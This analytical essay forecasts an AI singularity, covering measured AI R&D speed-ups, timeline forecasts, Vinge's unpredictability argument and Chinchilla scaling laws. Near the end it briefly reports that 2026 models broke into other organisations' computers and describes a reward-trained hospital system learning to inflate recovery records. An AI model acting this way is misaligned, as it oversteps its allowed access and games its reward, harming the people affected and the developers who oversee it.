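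A shortage of computing power could slow the take-off even if AI researchers were plentiful. Copies of an automated researcher would share the same chips, which they need both to think and to run experiments. If a new training idea works only at large scale, testing it takes a lot of computing power. This shortage would limit progress more as labour became cheaper. How much more depends on how well researchers could replace large experiments with small ones or with careful reasoning, which nobody has measured at the scale of a singularity.

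The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts the measurements themselves, mainly METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model repeatedly on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The chance usually falls as tasks get longer, and the 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a 12-hour horizon at that rate fails half of the tasks that take skilled people 12 hours, so the figure does not mean that it can work reliably for 12 hours.

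Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests like these favour tidy work, because a computer must be able to mark each attempt as a success or failure. He compared them with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research, and found that the tasks AI completed there were far shorter than the benchmark trend would suggest. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly than METR's curve or the forecast *AI 2027* implied.

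Naam's comparison is important because messy, poorly specified work may be what limits the loop. But it covers only a few months, and people's habits affect it, since researchers who don't trust a model with long tasks won't assign it any. It also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had released less detail than OpenAI but is the source of most of the evidence for a speed-up in 2026.

### The evidence of 2026

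In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date, and compared how well each curve predicted data held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. People developed that method, so faster progress is not by itself a sign that AI is speeding up its own development.

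Researchers tried to isolate AI's share by asking how much AI was helping the people who build it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. When the wording was kept the same, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written by May, Todd concluded that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration in AI progress.

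In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have risen eightfold. But if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The assumption about code quality is easy to doubt, because agents produce code so easily that it may be longer than necessary.

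Even a correct figure for one researcher's output would not give the speed of AI progress, which also depends on chips and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists, uses a series of simple models to connect the two. Its METR authors wrote in METR's research notes that the important question is whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", which roughly means a positive *d*. They did not claim that it already was. They wrote that the least certain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They said an acceleration might fizzle out for lack of data, computing power or experiments, or because the AI systems were improving mainly at research. They found none of these reasons overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They called their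 numerical estimates a very loose first draft.

Anthropic's safety policy calls for extra precautions once AI speeds up research enough to "make two years of progress in one", as Luisa Rodriguez puts it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), so the company had a practical reason to measure this speed-up. METR (2026) reviewed the company's early evidence, a February report on the risks of automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

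In August, Anthropic still believed that its models had not reached the threshold. In September it reported that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, based on ratings by its own models. It had still not found a sustained twofold speed-up. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

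### METR's November estimate

By then METR's researchers were working inside the company. From 12 August to 29 October, they examined unreleased models' scores and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

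The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical error under one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

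Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reservations from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, a concern similar to Naam's. The rate of improvement from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low, in which case some of the speed-up is only a return to normal. But if AI took over more of the research, the estimate would be too low for the coming year.

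METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. New data, more staff or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but Rodriguez reports that METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR gave little weight to an informal poll in which Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

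Readers cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the decision. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers did not entirely agree among themselves. The estimate is the best available, but it is largely an expert judgement that outsiders have to take on trust.

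Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. It made this decision because of how fast it was progressing and how capable it thought later models would be, not because of anything it had seen current models do, according to a regulatory filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The documentation for its newest released model, dated one day earlier, stated that this model had probably not met the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that even the older July models had already met it. Well-informed observers therefore disagreed by several months about when a recent event had taken place.

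In the feedback model, uncertainty about the speed-up makes a large difference to the forecast. If the total speed-up is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Suppose, as a rough guess, that capability doubled four times during the year in which this happened. Then 2 to the power of 4*d* equals 1.7, and *d* is about 0.19. If the total speed-up were 1.3 or 3 instead, with the same share due to AI, *d* would be about 0.08 or 0.34. If the first doubling takes four months, the blow-up is more than six years away with the lower value and about 19 months away with the higher one. Both estimates assume that *d* stays constant, which it can't do for ever.

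METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the following 12 months. But it had little confidence in that finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

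### Extending the curves

Forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons more often than any other series, and the result depends heavily on which year they start from. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days from the data since 2019, 131 days from the data since 2023, and 89 days from the data since 2024.

In February 2026 the best model had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take another 3.8 doublings. At 196 days per doubling, that would take about 24 months, until early 2028. It would take 16 months at 131 days per doubling, and 11 months at 89 days, until January 2027. Fitting the trend to a longer history averages out more noise but includes years when developers used other methods, while starting more recently captures the current methods but leaves few models to fit. The choice cannot be settled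 by statistics alone, because it depends on whether one thinks the methods changed for good in 2024.

An error in the starting point matters less. In March, METR corrected an assumption that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Starting 20 per cent lower delays the forecast by about a third of a doubling, or one to two months. But the later part of any such forecast is hard to test, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. It could not confirm a horizon of 167 hours with the same tasks.

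Forecasters also disagree about whether the line should be straight. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) noted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that predictions can differ vastly depending on how far people expect the trend to bend upwards. They wrote that it isn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to an AI system that could replace a company's programmers, so they had begun to use other evidence, including how much AI speeds up coding and how much revenue it earns.

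### How forecasts of the date have moved

Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of an intelligence explosion in that year. They publish their forecasts with dates and probabilities and revise them in public, so readers can see how they have changed.

While the scenario was being written, Kokotajlo's median date for the explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the scenario kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. One important reason was that the new model predicted a smaller AI speed-up of research before coding was fully automated. In August 2026, the group moved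 its dates slightly earlier and was somewhat more confident in them.

METR's estimate appeared less than three months after that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every member of the team forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They define it as AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces.

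METR found a larger speed-up than the group's model had predicted. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave a probability of less than 4 per cent that AI would raise the pace to at least 1.7 times normal by November. One miss does not prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but both of the group's revisions to its dates came mostly from the size of this speed-up, which outsiders could not observe. The December model had moved the dates back partly because it assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before full automation, and in November a larger speed-up moved them forward again. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also underestimated the speed-up; Mowshowitz notes that he had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

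The new forecasts also vary by method. Lifland and colleagues got a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's figure. When they also required AI's contribution to have been just 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending people's own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The earliest and latest results are sixteen months apart, although all of them start from much the same evidence. Mowshowitz, who accepts most of that evidence, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

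*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later dates. The median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80 per cent likely.

Different definitions can explain only a few of the twenty or so years between the two forecasts. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much broader standard than superhuman AI research. A company could meet the research standard well before it had a system that outdid most judges or historians. But Lifland's group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before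 2028, and that standard is about as demanding as the institute's.

Timing explains some of the rest. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's investigation began, and has since said that the median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress. The two groups also start from different assumptions. Forecasters who expect a strong loop treat the acceleration at Anthropic as its first stage, while those who expect bottlenecks can treat it as a gain that will run out once AI has taken over the easy parts of research. The next few generations of models should help show which view is right, because a positive *d* implies that the speed-up will keep growing.

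### What the speed would decide

The faster AI improves, the sooner evidence about it goes out of date. METR's investigation took 11 weeks. If capability doubles every four months, it goes through a little more than half a doubling in that time, and the findings still roughly describe the present when published. If capability doubled every week, the latest systems would be about 2,000 times as capable as the ones investigated by the time the findings appeared. The findings could stay current only if other AI systems did the measuring as fast as the research advanced.

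In a faster take-off, AI systems would also make more of their gains before slow institutions reacted. Even a two-year take-off would end before a trial of five-year survival reported its first result. A forecast for the end of that trial might then depend more on how patients fared and what regulators decided than on how fast the systems had improved.

The speed of the take-off would not determine whether people could foresee what the systems do. A forecaster could know the exact day a superhuman AI researcher would arrive and still not know which problem it would work on first or how it would solve it.

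## Can people predict what a more capable system will do?

The event horizon school has a general argument that nobody could know such things. LessWrong Wiki attributes its main premise, the first one below, to Vinge. In full, the argument runs:

1. Nobody can predict an agent without being at least as intelligent as that agent.
2. A superintelligence is more intelligent than any person.
3. So no person can predict what a superintelligence will do.
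4. After the singularity, superintelligences will produce technological progress.
5. So no person can predict technological progress after the singularity.

The argument is that people can't predict the results of superintelligences' work because they can't predict what superintelligences will do. This follows only if nobody can foresee a result without foreseeing the actions that produce it. That assumption is weaker than the first premise, though the first premise has problems too.

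### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. Suppose a person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

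The contradiction arises only for someone who predicts every decision correctly. Someone who predicted 99 decisions in 100 would still not match the superintelligence, because its advantage might lie in the hundredth. Some decisions are also easy to predict no matter who makes them. A chess player with only one legal move will make that move, however brilliant they are. Yampolskiy acknowledges that statistical predictions can still be better than random, and that unpredictability only limits how good they can get. He expects the limit to matter most when a superintelligence works in a domain new to people.

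The proof also doesn't account for how long a prediction takes. Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety, uses Deep Blue as an example, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. In principle, a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by doing all its computations on paper, as a reader objected in a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second would need over a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search. The prediction would come far too late to be useful as a forecast, but it shows that a person with a copy of the program and enough time can predict a system exactly without being as intelligent as the system.

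People can also predict a decision because someone has told them about it. A patient knows which operation the surgeon will perform tomorrow without being able to choose or perform it. If a superintelligence announced its plans honestly and kept to them, people could predict many of its actions in the same way. The first premise is therefore plausible only for forecasters who have to work out the decisions themselves in the time available.

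Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by surprise, meaning how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs. His rule of thumb is that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. Chess doesn't fit this rule. If a player has 20 legal moves and a spectator gives each a 5 per cent chance, seeing the move gives the spectator log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, whether the player is a club champion or a superintelligence. With only 20 possible moves, a calibrated spectator's average surprise cannot exceed that figure. This limit doesn't apply outside games, where nobody has a complete list of possible moves and a superintelligence might do something the forecaster never thought to give a probability.

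### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital states a narrower version of the first premise under the name *Vinge's Principle*. In domains too complicated for perfect play (unlike noughts and crosses), less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves, at least without a computer's help, to build a program that played better than they did.

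Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win, and the better it played, the surer they could be that it would beat an ordinary opponent. *Vingean uncertainty* is Arbital's term for this situation, in which an observer becomes less sure of an agent's actions but more sure of their outcome.

A forecast of a chess game's outcome doesn't have to come from forecasts of the moves. Arbital shows this by imagining a second player, RandomBlue. In each position, a spectator writes down a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, yet any sensible spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

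Suppose, to simplify, that in every position four moves look equally good to the spectator, but three of them are blunders that lose the game. The spectator gives each move a 25 per cent chance. Deep Blue finds the sound move every time. RandomBlue finds it one time in four, so its chance of playing ten moves without a blunder is (¼)¹⁰, or less than one in a million. The spectator's forecasts of single moves are well calibrated for both players, but they do not reflect that Deep Blue chooses a move because it is good, while RandomBlue chooses without regard to quality.

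For the same reason, a move that the spectator thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it. If Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found something that the spectator missed, and its opponent should expect a harder game.

Chess players measure how predictable a result is with the Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

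*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With a gap of 800 points, *E* is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over 100 games that could mean 99 wins and a loss, or 98 wins and two draws. The weaker player can be almost certain of losing without being able to name the moves that will do it. With a gap of 200 points, the expected score is only about 0.76, and between equals it is 0.5.

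The phrase "more intelligent" doesn't specify whom the player is being compared with. A spectator's ability to predict the moves depends on how much better the player is than the spectator, while predicting the result depends on how much better the player is than its opponent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. Under the formula, that score would be typical of a gap of about 60 points, although six games are too few to measure one. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves in that match, and they had no good reason to be confident of the result either.

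After a singularity, forecasters might often be in the same position as the programmers. If two superintelligences of similar ability wanted incompatible things, people might be unable to predict how the struggle would go or who would win. An AI system working alone on a scientific problem has no rival, but its success depends on how hard the problem is, and nobody knows that about an unsolved problem.

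### Known goals, fixed rules and clear results

Yudkowsky (2008) gives an everyday example of the same kind of knowledge in *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend offers to drive him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. To do so, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, and knows the city and plans well enough to get him there. He doesn't need to know where the journey starts.

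One reader replied that this was unremarkable because every thermostat works the same way. Anyone can predict the temperature of a room whose thermostat is set to 20 °C, but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The comparison is a good one because it shows that predictable outcomes don't require great intelligence, only a system that keeps correcting its course. It also suggests how the prediction can fail. If someone leaves the windows open on a freezing night and the heater is too weak, the room gets cold even though the thermostat is working perfectly.

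Chess outcomes are unusually easy to forecast because everybody knows what the players want, the rules stay the same, and nobody disputes who won. A field of knowledge often has none of these features. Historians disagree about what makes one explanation of a war better than another, so they have no agreed test for a forecast that AI will "improve" history. Legislatures keep changing the rules lawyers work under, sometimes in response to how lawyers have used them. Doctors have clearer measures, but a treatment that lengthens life may make it less comfortable, and patients differ about whether they prefer length or comfort.

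For discoveries, confidence in a system's ability supports a forecast that people will get an answer, but not a forecast of what the answer will be. Mathematics has fixed rules and clear results, as chess does, but a mathematician tries to find out which result is true, while a chess player tries to bring about a particular one. Being more intelligent doesn't let the mathematician choose the result. Someone with complete faith in AI could therefore have predicted that it would help settle the Jacobian conjecture without knowing whether it would do so by a proof or a counterexample. Similarly, an observer might be sure that a superintelligence would find a cure for a disease if one existed, but unsure whether one did.

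In a field that people understand poorly, a superintelligence might also use facts that people don't know. Yampolskiy quotes the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent's ability to win with options that people didn't imagine, couldn't have invented and wouldn't understand if they glimpsed them in advance. One argument for expecting this is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. This comparison is stronger evidence that a superintelligence's methods would surprise people than that its aims would. For example, a tenth-century physician could not have imagined antibiotics but would have immediately understood their purpose.

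Some systems are predictable on a large scale even though their details are not. Yampolskiy describes work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. For some automata, the only way to learn the exact pattern after a million steps is to run all million. Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of some of these while ignoring the small-scale details. Their result doesn't establish that research or society has a similarly simple large-scale description.

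### The debate of 1998

In 1998 several people interested in the singularity put the strong form of the event horizon thesis to Vinge, its best-known advocate. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment because conversations on the subject tended to wander. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and an open email debate followed for two weeks.

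Bostrom's comment separated three meanings of "singularity". *Verticality* is extremely fast technological change, *Superintelligence* is the creation of superhuman intelligence, and *Unpredictability* is the impossibility of knowing what comes afterwards. The first two could happen without the third, and Bostrom doubted that the third would hold. In *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had already objected to making unpredictability part of the definition. If a singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, he argued, it would not occur for anyone who could make some meaningful prediction, even if everything else looked like a singularity.

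His more serious objection was practical. He took unpredictability to mean that people could not know anything about the world after the singularity. Someone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because no action would seem more likely than any other to help.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, from a futurist website, takes the opposite view. It argues that people can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas beyond anything now conceivable, and can therefore expect profound changes without knowing what they will be. It also argues that people should act beforehand, since it would probably be too late to react once such beings existed. This is a good reason to take the subject seriously, but it doesn't fully answer Bostrom. To choose between two precautions, or even between building a superintelligence now and waiting, a government must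 think that one choice makes a good outcome more likely, which is already a prediction about the world after the singularity. Acting early therefore makes sense only if that world is partly predictable.

Vinge had compared people's understanding of superhuman beings to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly. He argued that because people can think abstractly and pool their knowledge, they might understand the general nature of minds much more capable than their own. He expected people's view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than end at a sharp horizon.

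Vinge's comparison with lower animals may support his point less than he intended. In the email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that insects predict some human behaviour quite well. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people who want to catch it, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. An insect's built-in picture of the world includes very little about people, but that little is often right. Finney concluded that people might likewise foresee some simple aspects of what superhuman beings do without understanding their thoughts.

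The weakness of this comparison is that insects had a very long time to adapt to large animals, and the species that adapted badly died out, so they aren't counted as failures. A butterfly's instinct to flee from a moving hand also doesn't protect it from a pesticide. People would meet a superintelligence with no history of adapting to one. Finney's argument does refute the claim that a less intelligent creature can predict nothing.

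Other critics looked for futures they could rule out. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, argued that an event is predictable if we can give some possibilities a higher probability than others, even if we can't be certain. By that standard, physical law already makes the future partly predictable. Relativity gives strong reasons to think that no technology will send signals faster than light, and quantum mechanics rules out a device that copies unknown quantum states. In a similar example that Yampolskiy cites from chemistry, even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

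Such exclusions are among the most reliable forecasts about a world after a singularity. They could still be wrong, since earlier generations also thought they knew the laws of nature. Their larger drawback is that they cover only what is possible, not what anyone will choose. Nielsen wasn't sure whether people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, and those institutions determine much of what happens to a profession.

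Economics can help predict choices. Bostrom thought that if many independent agents competed after the singularity, the need to act rationally would make parts of their behaviour predictable. For example, if any firm can rent an AI system for two dollars an hour, few firms will pay a person thirty dollars an hour for identical work. This forecast doesn't require knowing how the system thinks, but it assumes that firms compete, that the law lets them use the system and that customers don't prefer a person.

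Two months before the debate, Dan Clemmensen, another participant in the email discussions, had objected to forecasts of this kind from Hanson. He claimed that nobody could assign a probability to any physically possible action of a superintelligence. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people could. He asked whether Clemmensen meant anything more than that he had not yet thought of a method. Clemmensen answered that he could look up the black hole in the literature or ask an expert. Hanson then offered his own paper, which derived mathematical predictions about one important aspect of behaviour after a singularity. Clemmensen (1998) found it well reasoned, but objected that it began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how superintelligences would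 be built and what would motivate them.

Clemmensen's objection is fair, but it undercuts his own position. Hanson's predictions were conditional, and people can argue about how likely the conditions are, which already involves assigning probabilities. The objection justifies less confidence in such forecasts, but it falls well short of justifying their complete dismissal.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind of human level could understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhuman beings would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years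 he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

He had changed his mind partly because he thought the self-aware part of a superhuman being might be no greater than a human intellect. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the same might also be true of a superhuman one. Its conscious part would then resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by unconscious processes that took in far more information than any brain can. People could imagine such a being fairly easily, but they might not be able to predict what it would do, because its decisions would depend mostly on those intuitions.

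Vinge also recalled suggesting that, after the singularity, people might attain any goal they could state and whose success they could measure objectively. He accepted that Nielsen had found counterexamples. With an exception for whatever physics or logic forbids, this forecast is much like the one about Deep Blue, and it is surprisingly strong given that Vinge called the results unknowable. If it were correct, a patient with any curable disease could be confident of a cure without knowing how it would work. The forecast doesn't cover goals that people can't state or measure, and Vinge himself wondered what people would do next.

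Hanson had expected to examine a specific theory, but he concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans". His complaint applies to the milder claim in general: "less understandable" is hard to refute because Vinge named no measure of understanding and no amount by which it would fall. The strong claim is definite enough to test, and Nielsen's forecast that no signal will travel faster than light already counts against it.

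### Forecasting from the creators' values

Bostrom's comment, which Yampolskiy reproduces, also contained a more ambitious proposal. If superintelligences have the technology to make the world conform to their values, someone who knew those values would know roughly what the world would become. People will create the first superintelligence and can influence its values, so a forecaster could list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time. Each value corresponds to a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what is valued, and Bostrom thought the world would probably settle into one of these states. He was fairly confident that, along the way, a wave of space colonisation would spread outwards at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

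This applies the reasoning of the passenger on the way to the airport to the whole future, and it likewise lets the forecaster ignore the route. But anyone interested in medicine or law during the first decades after a singularity needs to know the route. Two superintelligences that both valued human health might differ over whether to begin with ageing or infectious disease, and over whether to leave human doctors in charge or replace them. Bostrom also admitted that even when a superintelligence's values are known, it may be hard to describe the outcome they favour. A forecaster who knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure would still have to work out what arrangement of matter contains the most of it.

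The proposal is also simplest if one set of values prevails. Several companies and governments may build superintelligences at about the same time, and the result could be a compromise that none of them wanted. Bostrom suspected that there would not be many independent competitors, but that is a separate forecast that depends partly on the speed of the take-off.

A worse problem arises if a system's values are not the ones its creators intended. Bostrom allowed for this but thought it would take a serious mistake. Deep Blue's programmers could be sure of its aim because they had written the rule by which it scored positions, but developers who train a system by reward don't write down its aim. If they reward a hospital's system whenever the records say that a patient has recovered, it might learn to cure patients or to get recoveries into the records, and the two could look the same during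 training. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, which neither company intended. The break-ins don't show what the models valued, if they valued anything, but they suggest that a developer's intentions are an unreliable guide to what its systems will do.

If a forecaster is wrong about a system's goal, the forecast gets worse as the system becomes more capable. Suppose a chess program has an 800-point advantage, and a spectator who thinks its goal is to win gives it a 0.99 chance of winning the next game. If its goal is actually to lose, it will almost certainly lose, and the forecast will then get a Brier score of 0.98, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. A weak program with the same goal might sometimes win by accident.

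A forecaster can allow for uncertainty about a system's goals by being no surer of the outcome than of the goals. If the system is certain to achieve its goals, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they are not the intended ones, the intended result has a probability of about 70 per cent. That probability is higher only if some of the unintended goals would lead to the same result. Inspecting the system might also help. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who hoped that people could predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by examining its design. For a trained network, that would mean finding its goals among billions of parameters.

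The safest forecasts of this type are about things that would be useful for almost any goal. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. If it contained superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables were there to carry electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. The idea that agents with different goals will seek many of the same means is called *instrumental convergence*. Yampolskiy considers such means universal among sufficiently intelligent agents. That may be too strong, since a system with a small task might finish it and stop. But a superintelligence with almost any large aims would have a use for energy, computing power and accurate physics and chemistry. People could therefore expect it to make progress in those sciences without knowing its values. Whether it would share what it learned with human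 chemists would depend on those values.

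## Does steady improvement in machine learning make its results predictable?

A superintelligence would probably advance physics and chemistry, but that doesn't establish how far or how soon. People who want numbers usually start from past progress in machine learning, because some of its curves are smooth enough for developers to plan chip purchases around them. If AI systems kept improving along such curves after a singularity, forecasters could at least extrapolate from them.

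### Scaling laws

The smoothest of these curves are scaling laws. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). It is the average, over a large body of text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. *N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it was trained on. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited training text, because nobody can be sure what a writer will put next. *A* and *B* determine how much loss the limits on model size and training text add, and the exponents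 *α* and *β* determine how quickly those amounts shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

Some of the published values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would need about a hundred times the computation and have a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.8862. Chinchilla's loss is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 7.2 equally likely next tokens. The larger model would reduce that number to 6.6, and no model of this kind could get below about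 6.2.

A developer could make that calculation before buying any chips, which is the best argument for expecting AI progress to be predictable. But the fit describes models from 2022, and developers have since come to rely on better data, reasoning models and training by reward. The formula has no term for any of these.

Even in 2022 the curve was less certain than it looked. Developers can use one quantity derived from the exponents to decide how to divide extra computing power between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues put it between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues put it at about 0.51, and calculated that such a narrow interval would have required about 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The discrepancy arose because DeepMind's program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, so its search for the best values stopped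 too early. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked the published chart and also got an interval more than forty times as wide as the original. DeepMind's main finding, that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, held up in both checks.

The mistake matters more the further one extrapolates. At Chinchilla's size, the original formula gives a loss about 0.05 lower than the corrected one. For a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text, the gap is 0.12, which is more than the improvement the corrected formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

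Better software can't remove this problem entirely. The usual method starts its search for the formula's five unknown numbers from 4,500 different points and keeps the best result. But different sets of numbers may fit the same data almost equally well, and they can give similar predictions for existing models but very different ones for much larger models. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) studies it in scaling laws.

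### A guarantee for systems that keep learning

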